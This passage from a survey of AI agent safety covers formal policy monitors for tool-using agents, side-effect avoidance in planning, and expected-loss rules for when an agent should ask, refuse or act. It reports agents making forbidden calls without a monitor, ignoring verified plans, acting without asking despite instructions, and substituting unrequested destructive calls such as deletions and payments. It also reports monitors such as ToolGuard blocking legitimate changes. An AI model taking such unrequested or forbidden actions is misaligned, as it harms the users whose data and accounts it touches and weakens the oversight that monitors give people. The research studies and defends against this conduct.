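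Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, chose default deny. Their monitor allows a call only if

(some permit holds) ∧ (every applicable requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no check ends in an error)

The last condition makes the monitor fail-closed, so missing or malformed data blocks the call. A proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, establishes that the program's decisions match a separate logical definition of the rules.

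Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, chose default allow for an assistant that handles medical records. Their base rule permits every action, and other rules forbid particular ones. An error in the monitor still blocks the tool call, so a system can be default-allow and fail-closed at once. One rule requires the agent to restate the patient's identity before it writes to a record. The rule lists the writing tools by name, so it won't apply to a new one until someone updates the list.

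Default deny can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes when permissions are narrow. Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read data but not to change it, then ran them on ordinary tasks from a second benchmark, DTap. The share of tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where few tasks need changes, it stayed at about 75%. Of the 1,918 tasks that agents completed only without the monitor, half were medical tasks in which the monitor had refused to register the patient. Most of the others needed a change that the agent had no permission to make.

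In the six non-medical domains, only about 15% of the calls the monitor stopped during ordinary tasks (2,310 of 15,291) were calls, such as general shell commands, whose effects it couldn't fully determine. The 12.5% therefore mostly reflects the permissions the researchers chose.

The harm from default allow is harder to measure, because it comes from actions nobody listed. On τ²-bench, LEANGUARD stopped 534 calls to tools with no permit, nearly all of them attempts by telecom agents to operate the customer's own device. But when agents ran without the monitor, the environment rejected all their invalid calls. Default deny for unlisted tools therefore prevented little harm there, though it would matter more in an environment where those tools work.

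### LEANGUARD: forbidden calls and completed tasks

Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules for the 43 tools in τ²-bench's retail, airline and telecom domains. Five Qwen language models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, then attempted 278 tasks in three conditions:

| Condition | Tasks completed | Forbidden calls carried out |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 72.7% | At least 33 |
| Monitor that only denies | 68.9% | 0 |
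| Monitor that also returns the broken rule and a hint | 70.9% | 0 |

The zeros follow from the design, since the monitor blocks every call its rules forbid. Average success fell by 3.8 points with a bare denial, which is statistically significant, and by 1.8 points with a reason, which isn't. With reasons, success fell by 7.9 points in retail but rose slightly in the other two domains.

The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 runs, or 2%. The true number may be higher, because nobody could check whether customers had consented. Agents rarely recovered from a denial by meeting the missing requirement and then carrying out the action. They did so in 5.5% of cases after a denial without a reason and 9.1% after a denial with one. Many of the denied actions should never have happened, so the recovery rate should not be close to 100%.

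A small edit can sometimes turn a denied call into an allowed one, partially satisfying the request. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, a program could reduce a payment of 70 to 40, provided the task permits a smaller amount. Sankar and colleagues searched for such edits and found a provably allowed one for 88 of 252 denials caused by the values in a call, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these edits redirected a refund to the original payment method. They ran the search after the conversations had ended, so its effect on task success is unknown. The search also requires someone to define in advance which edits preserve the customer's intention.

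### Soteria: acting on a partly verified plan

A monitor that judges one call at a time may block an agent after it has done something irreversible. Soteria, a system by He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, checks a whole plan first:

1. A language model writes a branching plan, using pre-verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellation.
2. A program tries to prove that every call meets its tool's preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path obeys the policy.
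3. If a proof fails, the language model receives the reason and revises the plan, up to eight times.
4. If the plan still isn't fully verified, Soteria uses the strongest partly verified one and warns the agent about the rules it couldn't prove.
5. While the agent acts, a monitor checks each call and blocks any that would break a rule.

In the normal guided mode, the agent may depart from the plan. If it is cancelling one booking and the customer also asks about another, for example, it can look up the second booking because this breaks no rule. A strict mode blocks the lookup because it isn't the plan's next step. Strict mode also accepts only fully verified plans, so it can't fall back on a partly verified one.

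With a partly verified plan, the monitor can still enforce rules about what must come before a call, such as checking whether a flight has departed before cancelling it. Rules about what must come after a call are harder to enforce, because blocking a single call cannot make an agent do something later, such as read a file back after writing it. Soteria checks for unfinished obligations at the end of the task, but a full proof would have shown in advance that the plan included the steps to meet them.

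The fallback was rarely needed in the one setting for which He and colleagues report counts, airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, where 65 of 68 plans passed every check. Without the sub-plans, only 38 of 60 passed.

The next table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule. Each cell lists the best result without Soteria (from an unguarded agent or one of three other monitoring systems), followed by Soteria's result.

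| Language model | Airline | Retail | File and document tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Soteria's agents broke no rules in any of these tests. Without the monitor, agents with verified plans and sub-plans still broke rules on the airline tasks, 12 times with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 times with Gemini 3 Flash, because an agent can ignore its plan.

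Counting only completions that break no rules favours Soteria on the file and document tasks. When completions that break rules also count, the unguarded Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of these tasks, compared with 18.6% under Soteria, and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 16.3%, compared with 9.3%. Which measure matters depends on how serious the broken rules are. One of these rules requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and skipping that step often does no harm. He and colleagues also corrected and added rules while auditing their results, so a new deployment might start with a less accurate rulebook.

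### How much of a policy formal rules can cover

These guarantees extend only to the requirements that someone has turned into rules. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined the τ²-bench airline policy, a policy for an in-car assistant and a medical-records policy that language models had written. They judged that program code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%:

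| Policy | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|
| Airline | 42 of 51 |
| In-car assistant | 17 of 18 |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 |

Nearly all of the 93 need only simple checks, such as whether a ticket belongs to the person cancelling it. The requirements that a program can't check concern tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common-sense judgements such as whether a customer has explicitly asked for compensation. A modeller could replace the last of these with a rule that the customer's reply must be exactly the word "compensation". A program can check this, but the rule would reject a customer who wrote "I'd like some money back".

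Kang and colleagues class 29 of the same airline policy's 43 requirements, about two thirds, as procedural and therefore outside what a check on a call's arguments can represent. This seems very different from Hong and colleagues' result, but the two studies differ mainly in what information the checker can use. Kang and colleagues' check uses only the call's arguments, such as the booking number and the amount. Hong and colleagues also allow a program to query the airline's database and show the customer a confirmation screen. By Kang and colleagues' labels, 10 of the 29 procedural requirements depend only on data from an earlier lookup, which a checker with database access could obtain. The other 19 depend at least partly on the conversation.

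Automatic translation leaves similar gaps. Mondl and colleagues used a language model to turn Hong and colleagues' medical policy into formal rules, but it produced none for four of the policy's eight sections. Those sections cover matters such as how the assistant presents itself and explains clinical reasoning. The privacy section has rules for two of its seven requirements.

The rules that did emerge were strict. When Mondl and colleagues replayed recordings of ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 79 of the 84 attempts to change a record in one set. Many of the blocked attempts had skipped a required confirmation. A recorded agent can't respond to a denial, so the replay doesn't show how often the agent would have asked for confirmation and then succeeded.

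As with translated goals, correct syntax is weak evidence of a good translation. *ActPlane* (2026) reports that a language model produced working rules for all 607 policies in its test, and only two needed a second attempt. But the test included only policies that an operating system can enforce. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes two further tests. Coverage means every relevant requirement has a rule, and faithfulness means each rule has a requirement that justifies it. To test faithfulness, its pipeline translates each rule back into ordinary language without access to the original, then compares the two.

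PolicyGuard, Kang and colleagues' own system, uses a second language model instead of formal rules. Before each call that would change something, this model reads the whole conversation, the policy and a generated checklist, then approves the call or explains what is missing. ToolGuard, another system, checks only a call's arguments. The next table shows the share of airline tasks that agents completed correctly in all four attempts.

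| Language model | No check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard hurt Claude Sonnet 4.6 mainly by blocking legitimate changes. On tasks that required a change, ToolGuard cut the success rate from 50% to 19%, whereas PolicyGuard raised it to 58%. PolicyGuard's approvals depended heavily on the conversation. When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from a version of PolicyGuard without the checklist, GPT-5.4 completed none of 104 attempts at such tasks.

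PolicyGuard does not prove its judgements, and its checklist also contains errors. The checklist states 34 of the 43 airline requirements exactly and eight partly, and omits the rule against changing cabin class after a passenger has flown part of the booking. Hong and colleagues recommend using code for every critical requirement that code can enforce and language models for the rest. An agent that follows this advice should record which kind of check approved each action, because only the code can guarantee that its rule holds.

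## Side effects the model cannot represent

The fallbacks described so far start when a search fails, a monitor blocks a call or a plan stops working. None of these happens with Request D. The robot follows a valid plan and delivers box1 to the office, but it leaves mud on a clean rug because nothing in the model favours the detour through the kitchen.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) classifies negative side effects by seven properties, including severity, reversibility, whether the agent can avoid them, and whether they prevent it from completing its task. Designers can fairly easily spot side effects that prevent the agent from completing its task, but they usually struggle to foresee the others. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle,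 smearing the mess around the house.

Definitions of "side effect" differ in whether they refer to the world or to the model. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) counts any change a plan makes in the real world that the goal didn't explicitly prescribe. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) counts changes to the modelled state. By the model-based definition, both routes in Request D have the same three side effects: the robot is now in the office, the robot is no longer in the mailroom, and box1 is no longer in the mailroom. Only the real-world definition includes the dirty rug. Both definitions also cover harmless changes, so researchers call the unwanted ones negative side effects.

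Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) define side effects more narrowly in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, counting only those that would remain if the agent optimised its stated objective perfectly. The dirty rug also meets this definition, because the direct route is the best plan for the goal as written, so a better planner wouldn't prevent it.

### How a goal comes to omit a side effect

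Klassen and colleagues list six reasons why a goal may fail to mention a side effect. Here they are, applied mostly to the office:

1. **The person doesn't think of it.** Someone who wants box1 may not consider the state of the robot's wheels.
2. **The person misreads a predicate.** They may not know, for instance, how small an object has to be before the model counts it as "small".
3. **The person doesn't know the whole vocabulary.** The model may have a predicate for dirt that the person has never seen.
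4. **The model has no vocabulary for the effect.** This is the case in Request D.
5. **The model wrongly rules the effect out.** It may have a predicate for dirt but no action that makes anything dirty, so the person sees no need to protect the rug.
6. **The person expects common sense.** They may assume that any robot would keep mud off a clean rug.

If the model has a predicate for dirt and correctly describes how rugs get dirty, a person can add "the rug is not dirty" to the goal, and the planner will reject the direct route. Without the predicate, even someone looking at the muddy wheels can't write that goal.

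A modeller may still be able to protect the rug indirectly by forbidding the robot to move straight from the mailroom to the office, since the office model lists both rooms. But the ban would also apply when the wheels were dry or the rug was at the cleaner's, and somebody must know about the rug before they can write the ban.

Klassen and colleagues expect some of these omissions to become more common when planning models are learned from data, because the people who write the goals will no longer build the model's vocabulary. But a learned model's vocabulary may also be very large and could include side effects that nobody thought to mention. Since nobody can list everything an action changes (the ramification problem), a larger vocabulary leaves out fewer effects but still leaves out some.

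### Minimising change and protecting others' options

If the model does represent the side effect, a planner can avoid it even if avoiding it isn't part of the goal. The simplest method is to look for a plan that changes as few facts as possible outside the goal. Klassen and colleagues do this with an ordinary planner by adding bookkeeping steps to the end of the task. After the plan reaches its goal, the planner must check each fact outside the goal, and each one that has changed adds a penalty of 1. The plan with the lowest total penalty is therefore the one that changes the fewest of these facts.

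In Request D, this would make things worse. A robot that delivers box1 and stays in the office has changed three facts. If it drives back to the mailroom, the only remaining change is that box1 is no longer there. The shortest plan that leaves only one change crosses the rug twice.

Counting facts also ignores which changes matter to anyone. In Klassen and colleagues' main example, a robot truck has to reach a factory but leaks oil on every map cell it touches. A beaver and a raccoon can't enter oily cells. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells.

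| What the planner minimises | Facts changed | Animals' goals blocked | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond reaching the factory | 17 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 s |
| Changed facts | 13 | 3 of 3 | 20.2 s |
| Blocked goals | Not reported | 1 of 3 | 38.0 s |

The planner that counted facts had no reason to clean the particular cells that the animals needed. The planner that counted blocked goals minimised

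Σ w(h) · I(h is unreachable after the plan)

where each h pairs a possible goal with the agent that may want it, w(h) is its weight, and I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. To compute this, the planner saves the state in which the truck has finished. It then tries to reach each animal's goal using that animal's actions, restoring the saved state after each attempt, and pays w(h) for every goal it has to give up.

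On the other 11 test problems, this method blocked no goals, while ordinary planning blocked at least one goal on four of them. On one problem, minimising changed facts blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. It also matters that the planner considers other agents' abilities as well as the robot's own. In Klassen and colleagues' example, a tall robot puts an object on a high shelf that it can still reach but shorter agents can't.

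Someone has to list the possible goals, and the model has to be able to express them. The office model cannot express the goal of keeping the rug clean, so no plan in that model can count as blocking that goal.

### Asking which features may change

Besides asking what a person wants, a robot can ask what it may change along the way. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, divide the features of an environment into free features, which the robot may change; locked features, which it may not; and unknown features, which it treats as locked until a person tells it otherwise.

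In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. The alternatives involve opening a door and, on some routes, moving a box. The robot asks only about relevant features, which are those its best route would change under some combination of answers. It therefore doesn't ask about another box and another door, which no best route would change.

The 2018 method is for a robot that already has a safe but possibly slow route and may ask the person one question about a limited number of features. It chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret, meaning how much worse off the robot would be, in the worst case, than if it had asked the best alternative question of the same size.

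Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, describe a robot that has no route it knows to be safe. It asks a person about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe route or proves that none exists, in which case it stops and tells the person that it can't achieve the goal safely.

Asking questions in a good order saves the person time. Suppose two routes lead to the switch. Both require opening the same door, but one also dirties a carpet and the other moves a box. The probability that the robot is allowed to open the door is 0.5, and the probability is 0.6 each for dirtying the carpet and moving the box. If the robot asks about the door first, it needs 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" rules out both routes. If it starts with the carpet because a "yes" is more likely, it needs 2.24.

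Both papers assume that the robot starts with a complete list of features. The office robot's list covers where things are, what the robot is holding and which rooms are locked, so it could ask whether it may move box2, but not whether it may dirty a rug. For Request D, it needs to change only its own location and the state of box1. The request clearly permits both changes, so the robot would ask nothing and take the direct route.

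### Learning a penalty, with slack

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) starts with an agent that has no information about its side effects. Its main example is very close to Request D. A robot pushes a box across a rug and dirties the rug because its model leaves out how pushing affects rugs.

They define a negative side effect over a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions:

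ζ = (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ)

N(ζ, E) is the probability that the side effect occurs when the agent follows ζ in environment E. The agent may not know N. A side effect is Markovian if it follows immediately from one action in one state, regardless of what happened earlier. It is avoidable if the agent can complete its task while keeping N at zero. A separate function gives the penalty, which depends on how much the user minds the side effect.

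The agent has two objectives in strict order. It completes its task as well as it can, and only then reduces the penalty. This is a lexicographic Markov decision process, so called because it ranks objectives in the way a dictionary ranks letters, with later ones only breaking ties. Under a perfectly strict order, the robot would protect the rug only if doing so cost nothing. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore allow some slack, δ. The agent may follow any policy π (a rule that gives an action for each state) for which

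V₁*(s₀) − V₁^π(s₀) ≤ δ

Here V₁^π(s₀) is the expected task reward when the agent starts in s₀ and follows π, and V₁*(s₀) is the best achievable value. Among the policies that satisfy this condition, the agent chooses the one with the lowest expected penalty.

To find the smallest slack that avoids the side effect entirely, a program solves the task, disables every action that causes the side effect, and solves the task again. The slack is the difference between the two values. For Request D, let each action cost 1 and let dirtying the rug carry a penalty of 5:

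| Route | Task cost | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the office | 3 | 5 |
| Through the kitchen | 4 | 0 |

The required slack is 4 − 3 = 1. With a slack of 1 or more, the robot goes through the kitchen. With a slack of 0.5, it crosses the rug, even if the penalty is 5,000, because raising the penalty doesn't increase the slack. With a slack of 20, it would take up to 20 extra moves to avoid a single smear if there were no shorter clean route. If someone also locked the kitchen, no clean route would remain, the program would return an infinite slack, and the user would have to decide how much delay to accept to reduce the damage.

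Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical. They note that the agent would have to put avoiding safety-critical side effects ahead of the task.

### How the agent learns the penalty

The agent can collect information about penalties in several ways:

| Feedback | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | A person gives the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | People seldom know exact penalties |
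| Strict approval | A person rejects every action that has a negative side effect | The agent can't tell mild effects from severe ones |
| Lenient approval | A person rejects only actions with severe effects | The agent never learns about mild ones |
| Corrections | A person watches, stops the robot and names a better action | Someone must supervise constantly |
| Demonstrations | A person performs the task, and the agent assumes that its own differing actions are bad | The agent learns nothing about situations the person didn't show |
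| Exploration | The agent tries actions itself and receives penalties | It may do damage, and a simulator needs penalties that someone has specified |

A statistical model then uses this data to predict penalties for situations the agent hasn't met, and the agent plans again with the predictions.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on box-pushing and simulated driving, using 15-by-15 grids and penalties of 5 for mild side effects and 10 for severe ones. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced the penalties with 500 samples. Corrections needed relatively few samples because each one supplied an acceptable action. Demonstrations were less reliable, and adding more didn't always help. Avoiding the side effects required fairly little slack, typically within 15% of the task's expected cost.

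These experiments gave the agent the features it needed. In box-pushing, the statistical model received two inputs, whether the robot was pushing the box and what type of surface it was on. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type, which is irrelevant to the task, the agent became worse at avoiding the side effect. Pushing was penalised on the rug but not on the bare floor, and a model that can't tell these cases apart has to predict one average penalty for every push. The robot can then lower its predicted penalty only by pushing less, which favours the shortest route even if that route crosses the rug.

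The office robot is better placed, because its model distinguishes the move from the mailroom to the office from every other move. A few corrections could teach it to avoid that move without any predicate for rugs or dirt. But suppose its wheels are muddy on only one day in four. The average penalty is 5 × 1/4 = 1.25, and the model doesn't distinguish muddy days from dry ones. The robot therefore takes the detour every day if its slack is 1, and crosses the rug every day if its slack is less. It can't choose the right route for each day until its model has a feature for muddy wheels or something that predicts them, such as rain.

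Conflicting feedback can warn an agent that it lacks a concept. Innes and Lascarides's agent inferred this when an expert gave opposite advice in situations that looked identical, and an office robot could use contradictory penalties in the same way. But the robot would get this warning only after it had dirtied the rug and somebody had complained.

Some side effects also depend on what happened earlier. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car whose user tolerates an occasional fast drive through a puddle but not frequent splashing. The car's state doesn't include a count of puddles. The paper's method learns a small separate controller that summarises the trip so far and predicts how bad the side effect will be, without rebuilding the car's own model. However,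 the controller relies on a labelling function to indicate, for example, whether the car has just driven through a puddle near pedestrians. A designer still has to supply that function, and with it the vocabulary the car's model lacks.

### Letting a person choose the plan

If the robot offers a choice of plans, a person can avoid a side effect that the model doesn't represent. Klassen and colleagues point to a method that Nguyen, Do and colleagues published in 2012 for users whose preferences the planner doesn't fully know. The planner generates a varied set of plans, and the user picks one. Someone who knows about the rug can choose the route through the kitchen without changing the model.

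Asking a person to choose between plans works only if the plans differ in the way that matters. Both routes in Request D end in the same modelled state, so a planner that looked for variety in final states would offer only one of them. It would have to look for variety in the actions or the rooms visited. A list of actions such as "move from the mailroom to the office" doesn't mention a rug, so a line on a floor plan would probably be more useful. Klassen and colleagues also warn that choosing plans may take more human effort than is available, and few people would want to approve a route for every parcel.

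### Reshaping the environment

Another option is to leave the robot's model alone and move the rug. In the second half of their 2022 paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping. It resembles the environment design discussed earlier, in which a colleague unlocks the archive, but its purpose is to prevent damage and not to make a task possible. It works as follows:

1. The robot plans its task and shows a person some sample trajectories.
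2. The person estimates the penalty that the side effects will cause.
3. If the penalty is too high, the person picks the modification ω with the highest utility, U(ω) = (penalty before − penalty after) − cost of ω.
4. The robot plans again in the modified environment. If it can no longer complete its task within the allowed slack, the person undoes the change.
5. They repeat this until the penalty is acceptable or no modification is worth its cost.

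In the box-pushing test, dirtying the rug had a penalty of 5. Removing the rug reduced utility by 0.4 per unit of its area, and covering it with a protective sheet reduced utility by 0.2 per unit. For a rug of six units, removal has a utility of 5 − 2.4 = 2.6 and the sheet has a utility of 5 − 1.2 = 3.8, so the person covers the rug.

The gap in the robot's model is an advantage here. The office model has no facts about rugs, so covering a rug with a sheet or removing it can't change the robot's plan. Saisubramanian and colleagues call such a modification policy-preserving and prove that the robot can still complete its task. A sheet also protects the rug whichever route the robot takes. Blocking the path over the rug, however, would require the robot to plan a new route.

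The box-pushing environment had 24 possible modifications, and the person (simulated by a program) needed to see at most five trajectories to find a modification that prevented the side effect. In the driving test, trying all the modifications removed the side effect after ten trajectories, while trying four modifications only reduced it. Learning from feedback failed in both tests. However, the comparison favoured shaping, because the agent that learned from feedback lacked the necessary features and, in box-pushing, had no slack for a detour.

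Shaping can prevent side effects that the robot can't avoid, such as dirtying a rug that covers the whole floor. But the person must have control over the environment and the skill to change it, and a permanent change may interfere with later tasks or other robots. The experiments also assumed that the person could estimate the penalty correctly. In an office, somebody has to notice the mud or anticipate it before the robot sets off.

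### How often tool-using agents cause side effects

Recent tests measure side effects in agents that send emails, edit files and make payments. These agents have no planning model, but their tools limit what they can do in a similar way. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specifies which changes the user has authorised. A program records every change the agent makes and counts any unauthorised change as collateral damage, apart from minor bookkeeping. For example, an agent asked to cancel one meeting causes collateral damage if it also cancels the rest of the series.

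Eleven language models attempted each task once. They caused collateral damage in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. About half of the affected runs included a change visible outside the organisation. Damage was about twice as common when the target was linked to other items, such as a recurring meeting or a related ticket.

On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the runs that reached their goal caused collateral damage. The rate across all tasks was 12.8%, but this overstates the problem because it includes ambiguous tasks, where the agent should ask before acting and every run counts as successful. On ambiguous tasks, the agents made a change without asking in 38.8% of runs, despite an instruction to ask. In a smaller study of three models, a policy of confirming changes first reduced collateral damage by 52% to 71%, but it also lowered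 the share of runs that reached their goal by 13 to 17 percentage points. Developers have since released newer versions of several of these models, so current rates may be lower.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, examined runs on a widely used test of function calling, in which agents operate simulated services such as a file system, a messaging app and a trading account. They counted destructive calls that the task didn't require, including deletions, payments and messages to other people. These calls were especially common when a function that the agent needed was missing:

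| Model | Unrequested destructive calls, ordinary tasks | With a needed function missing |
|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-3B | 17 | 129 |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 21 | 118 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 48 | 104 |

The agents substituted a destructive function for the missing one, much as a translator might turn "water the plant" into a goal of moving it. Even a request that the tools can't satisfy can therefore cause side effects. The three models in the table are small, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made only 17 unrequested destructive calls on the ordinary tasks. Llama-xLAM-2-8B completed more of these tasks than Claude Sonnet 5.5 (77.0% against 71.5%), but fewer (62.5% against 69.0%) when runs with unrequested destructive calls or duplicated changes counted as failures.

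Kovalenko and Redchych also added labels to the function descriptions, stating which functions were read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. The labels made no measurable difference to any of the eight models they tested, although the models had no instructions to use them. The models rarely asked for permission. Of 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than six with the user's confirmation for every such call.

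A planner can't ignore an effect that its model includes and a constraint forbids. Adding a missing effect to the model therefore helps a formally constrained agent more than a label helps an agent that can disregard the label.

Both tests detect only side effects that their simulated services record. If an agent sends the right message to the right customer at three in the morning, the run passes, because the simulation does not record whether the message wakes the customer.

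## Choosing between refusing, asking, extending and falling back

When an agent notices that a request goes beyond its model, it can usually respond in more than one way. A robot with no umbrella on its object list could refuse to fetch one, ask where to find one, or assume there is one in the kitchen and look there. The best choice depends on how likely each response is to go wrong and how much harm a mistake would do.

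### Comparing expected losses

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a program that faced a similar choice. LookOut read a user's email and estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. The expected utility of acting is

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

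where u is the value of an outcome to the user. The formulas for asking and doing nothing have the same form. Typically, acting is best if the user wants the service, doing nothing is best if the user doesn't, and asking is acceptable in both cases. LookOut therefore had two thresholds. It did nothing when p was below the lower one, asked when p was between them, and acted when p was above the upper one.

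A similar rule exists for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. In the cost-based version stated in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, the classifier declines when the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from declining.

Suppose, for illustration, that the office robot's penalties are 100 for a wrong action, 10 for a refusal, 2 for a question and 0 for a correct action. Let e be the chance that acting would be wrong, and q the chance that a question gets a usable answer. If the robot asks and gets no usable answer, it refuses.

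| Response | Expected loss | With q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 100e | 100e |
| Refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Ask | 2 + 10(1 − q) | 4 |

By Chow's rule, acting is better than refusing with these losses when e is below 10%. With q = 0.8, asking has an expected loss of 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4, so it is better than acting once e exceeds 4%. Asking is also better than refusing, so this robot would never refuse without asking first. Refusing is better than asking only when q is below 0.2.

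An error chance below 4% is realistic for many requests. In the earlier example based on Claude Opus 4's error rates, fewer than 1% of the requests the translator accepted were inexpressible, although that figure excludes other errors, such as an outdated initial state. The robot could therefore act on most accepted requests without asking, and ask when it has a specific reason for doubt, such as two boxes that fit the description.

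The calculation assumes that the robot always acts correctly after a usable answer. If it still acts wrongly with probability r, the expected loss from asking is 4 + 80r. Refusing is better than asking when r exceeds 7.5%.

### Keeping the threshold outside the language model

A designer could put the threshold in the translator's prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes this for tests of language models. The prompt would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. The office robot's stakes have the same 1-to-9 ratio, since a correct action is 10 better than a refusal and a wrong one is 90 worse.

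Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether language models follow such instructions, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The threshold also had little effect when the prompt stated the probability that the model's answer was correct. Larger models may do better. Moon reports that four frontier models in an earlier study abstained more as t rose. But with t at 0.75 or 0.9, all four still scored below a model that never answered.

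An ordinary program should therefore compare e with the threshold, but it still needs a good estimate of e. When Moon calibrated such a program on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the program scored worse at t = 0.75 than the prompt with the extra line. KnowNo's conformal thresholds also depend on calibration cases, so either method could fail if people's requests change.

### Reversibility

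A box in the wrong room is easy to carry back, but a shredded document is gone. The loss from a wrong action changes the thresholds in proportion:

| Loss from a wrong action | Asking beats acting if e exceeds | Refusing beats acting if e exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | Never |
| 100 | 4% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 1% |

A reversible mistake does little harm only if somebody notices it. Suppose the loss is 10 when someone notices and 100 when nobody does, and people notice nine mistakes in ten. The average loss is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19, so the robot should ask once e exceeds about 21%, rather than 40%.

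*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into a method called REVOIR. A language model proposes what the user might want. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks only if the expected result of asking, minus a penalty for asking, is better than that of acting. If the user can correct the agent afterwards, REVOIR also simulates the corrections, since acting can then also reveal what the user wants. In tests on ambiguous questions, REVOIR found that asking often had no advantage over answering and being corrected.

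On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences. A language model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. General-purpose reasoning was a poor substitute because agents that relied on it asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. Language models simulated the users in these tests, so real people might correct mistakes less reliably.

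### Time pressure

Horvitz notes that doing nothing is worse for a user in a hurry, which lowers the threshold for acting. If a refusal means a loss of 30 for the office robot's user instead of 10, acting is better than refusing when the chance of error, e, is below 30%. But asking has an expected loss of only 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 8, so the robot should still ask when e is above 8%. If waiting for the answer adds a loss of 25, the expected loss from asking rises to 33, which is worse than refusing. The robot should then act if e is below 30% and otherwise refuse.

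When the user is concentrating on something else, the effect is the opposite, because an unwanted action is more disruptive. LookOut therefore waited longer before offering help with a long email. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that several theories predict a question's value depends on its timing, but offer no measurements. A delivery robot should ask "which box?" before it sets off, because if it is corrected at the office door, it has to make a second trip.

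### The cost of checking a model change

Extending the model takes work once, but can help with every later request. Suppose the robot is physically able to water plants, and we count the work of writing and testing a watering action as a loss of 500. If the robot then gets 2% of waterings wrong, the average loss per request is 2, instead of 10 for a refusal. This saves 8 per request, so the extension makes up for the initial loss after 500/8 ≈ 63 requests.

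The modeller could reduce the cost to 100 by running fewer tests. But suppose those tests miss a mistake in a definition that other actions share, and the mistake adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of an error in each of the next 1,000 deliveries. If each error loses 100, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.005 × 100 = 500, which is more than the modeller saved. An edit to a widely used action therefore needs more checking than an object that the robot adds for one errand.

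However many requests would benefit, these calculations can't override a prohibition, which only the person responsible for it may change.

### The rule applied to the four requests

| Request | Comparison | Response |
|---|---|---|
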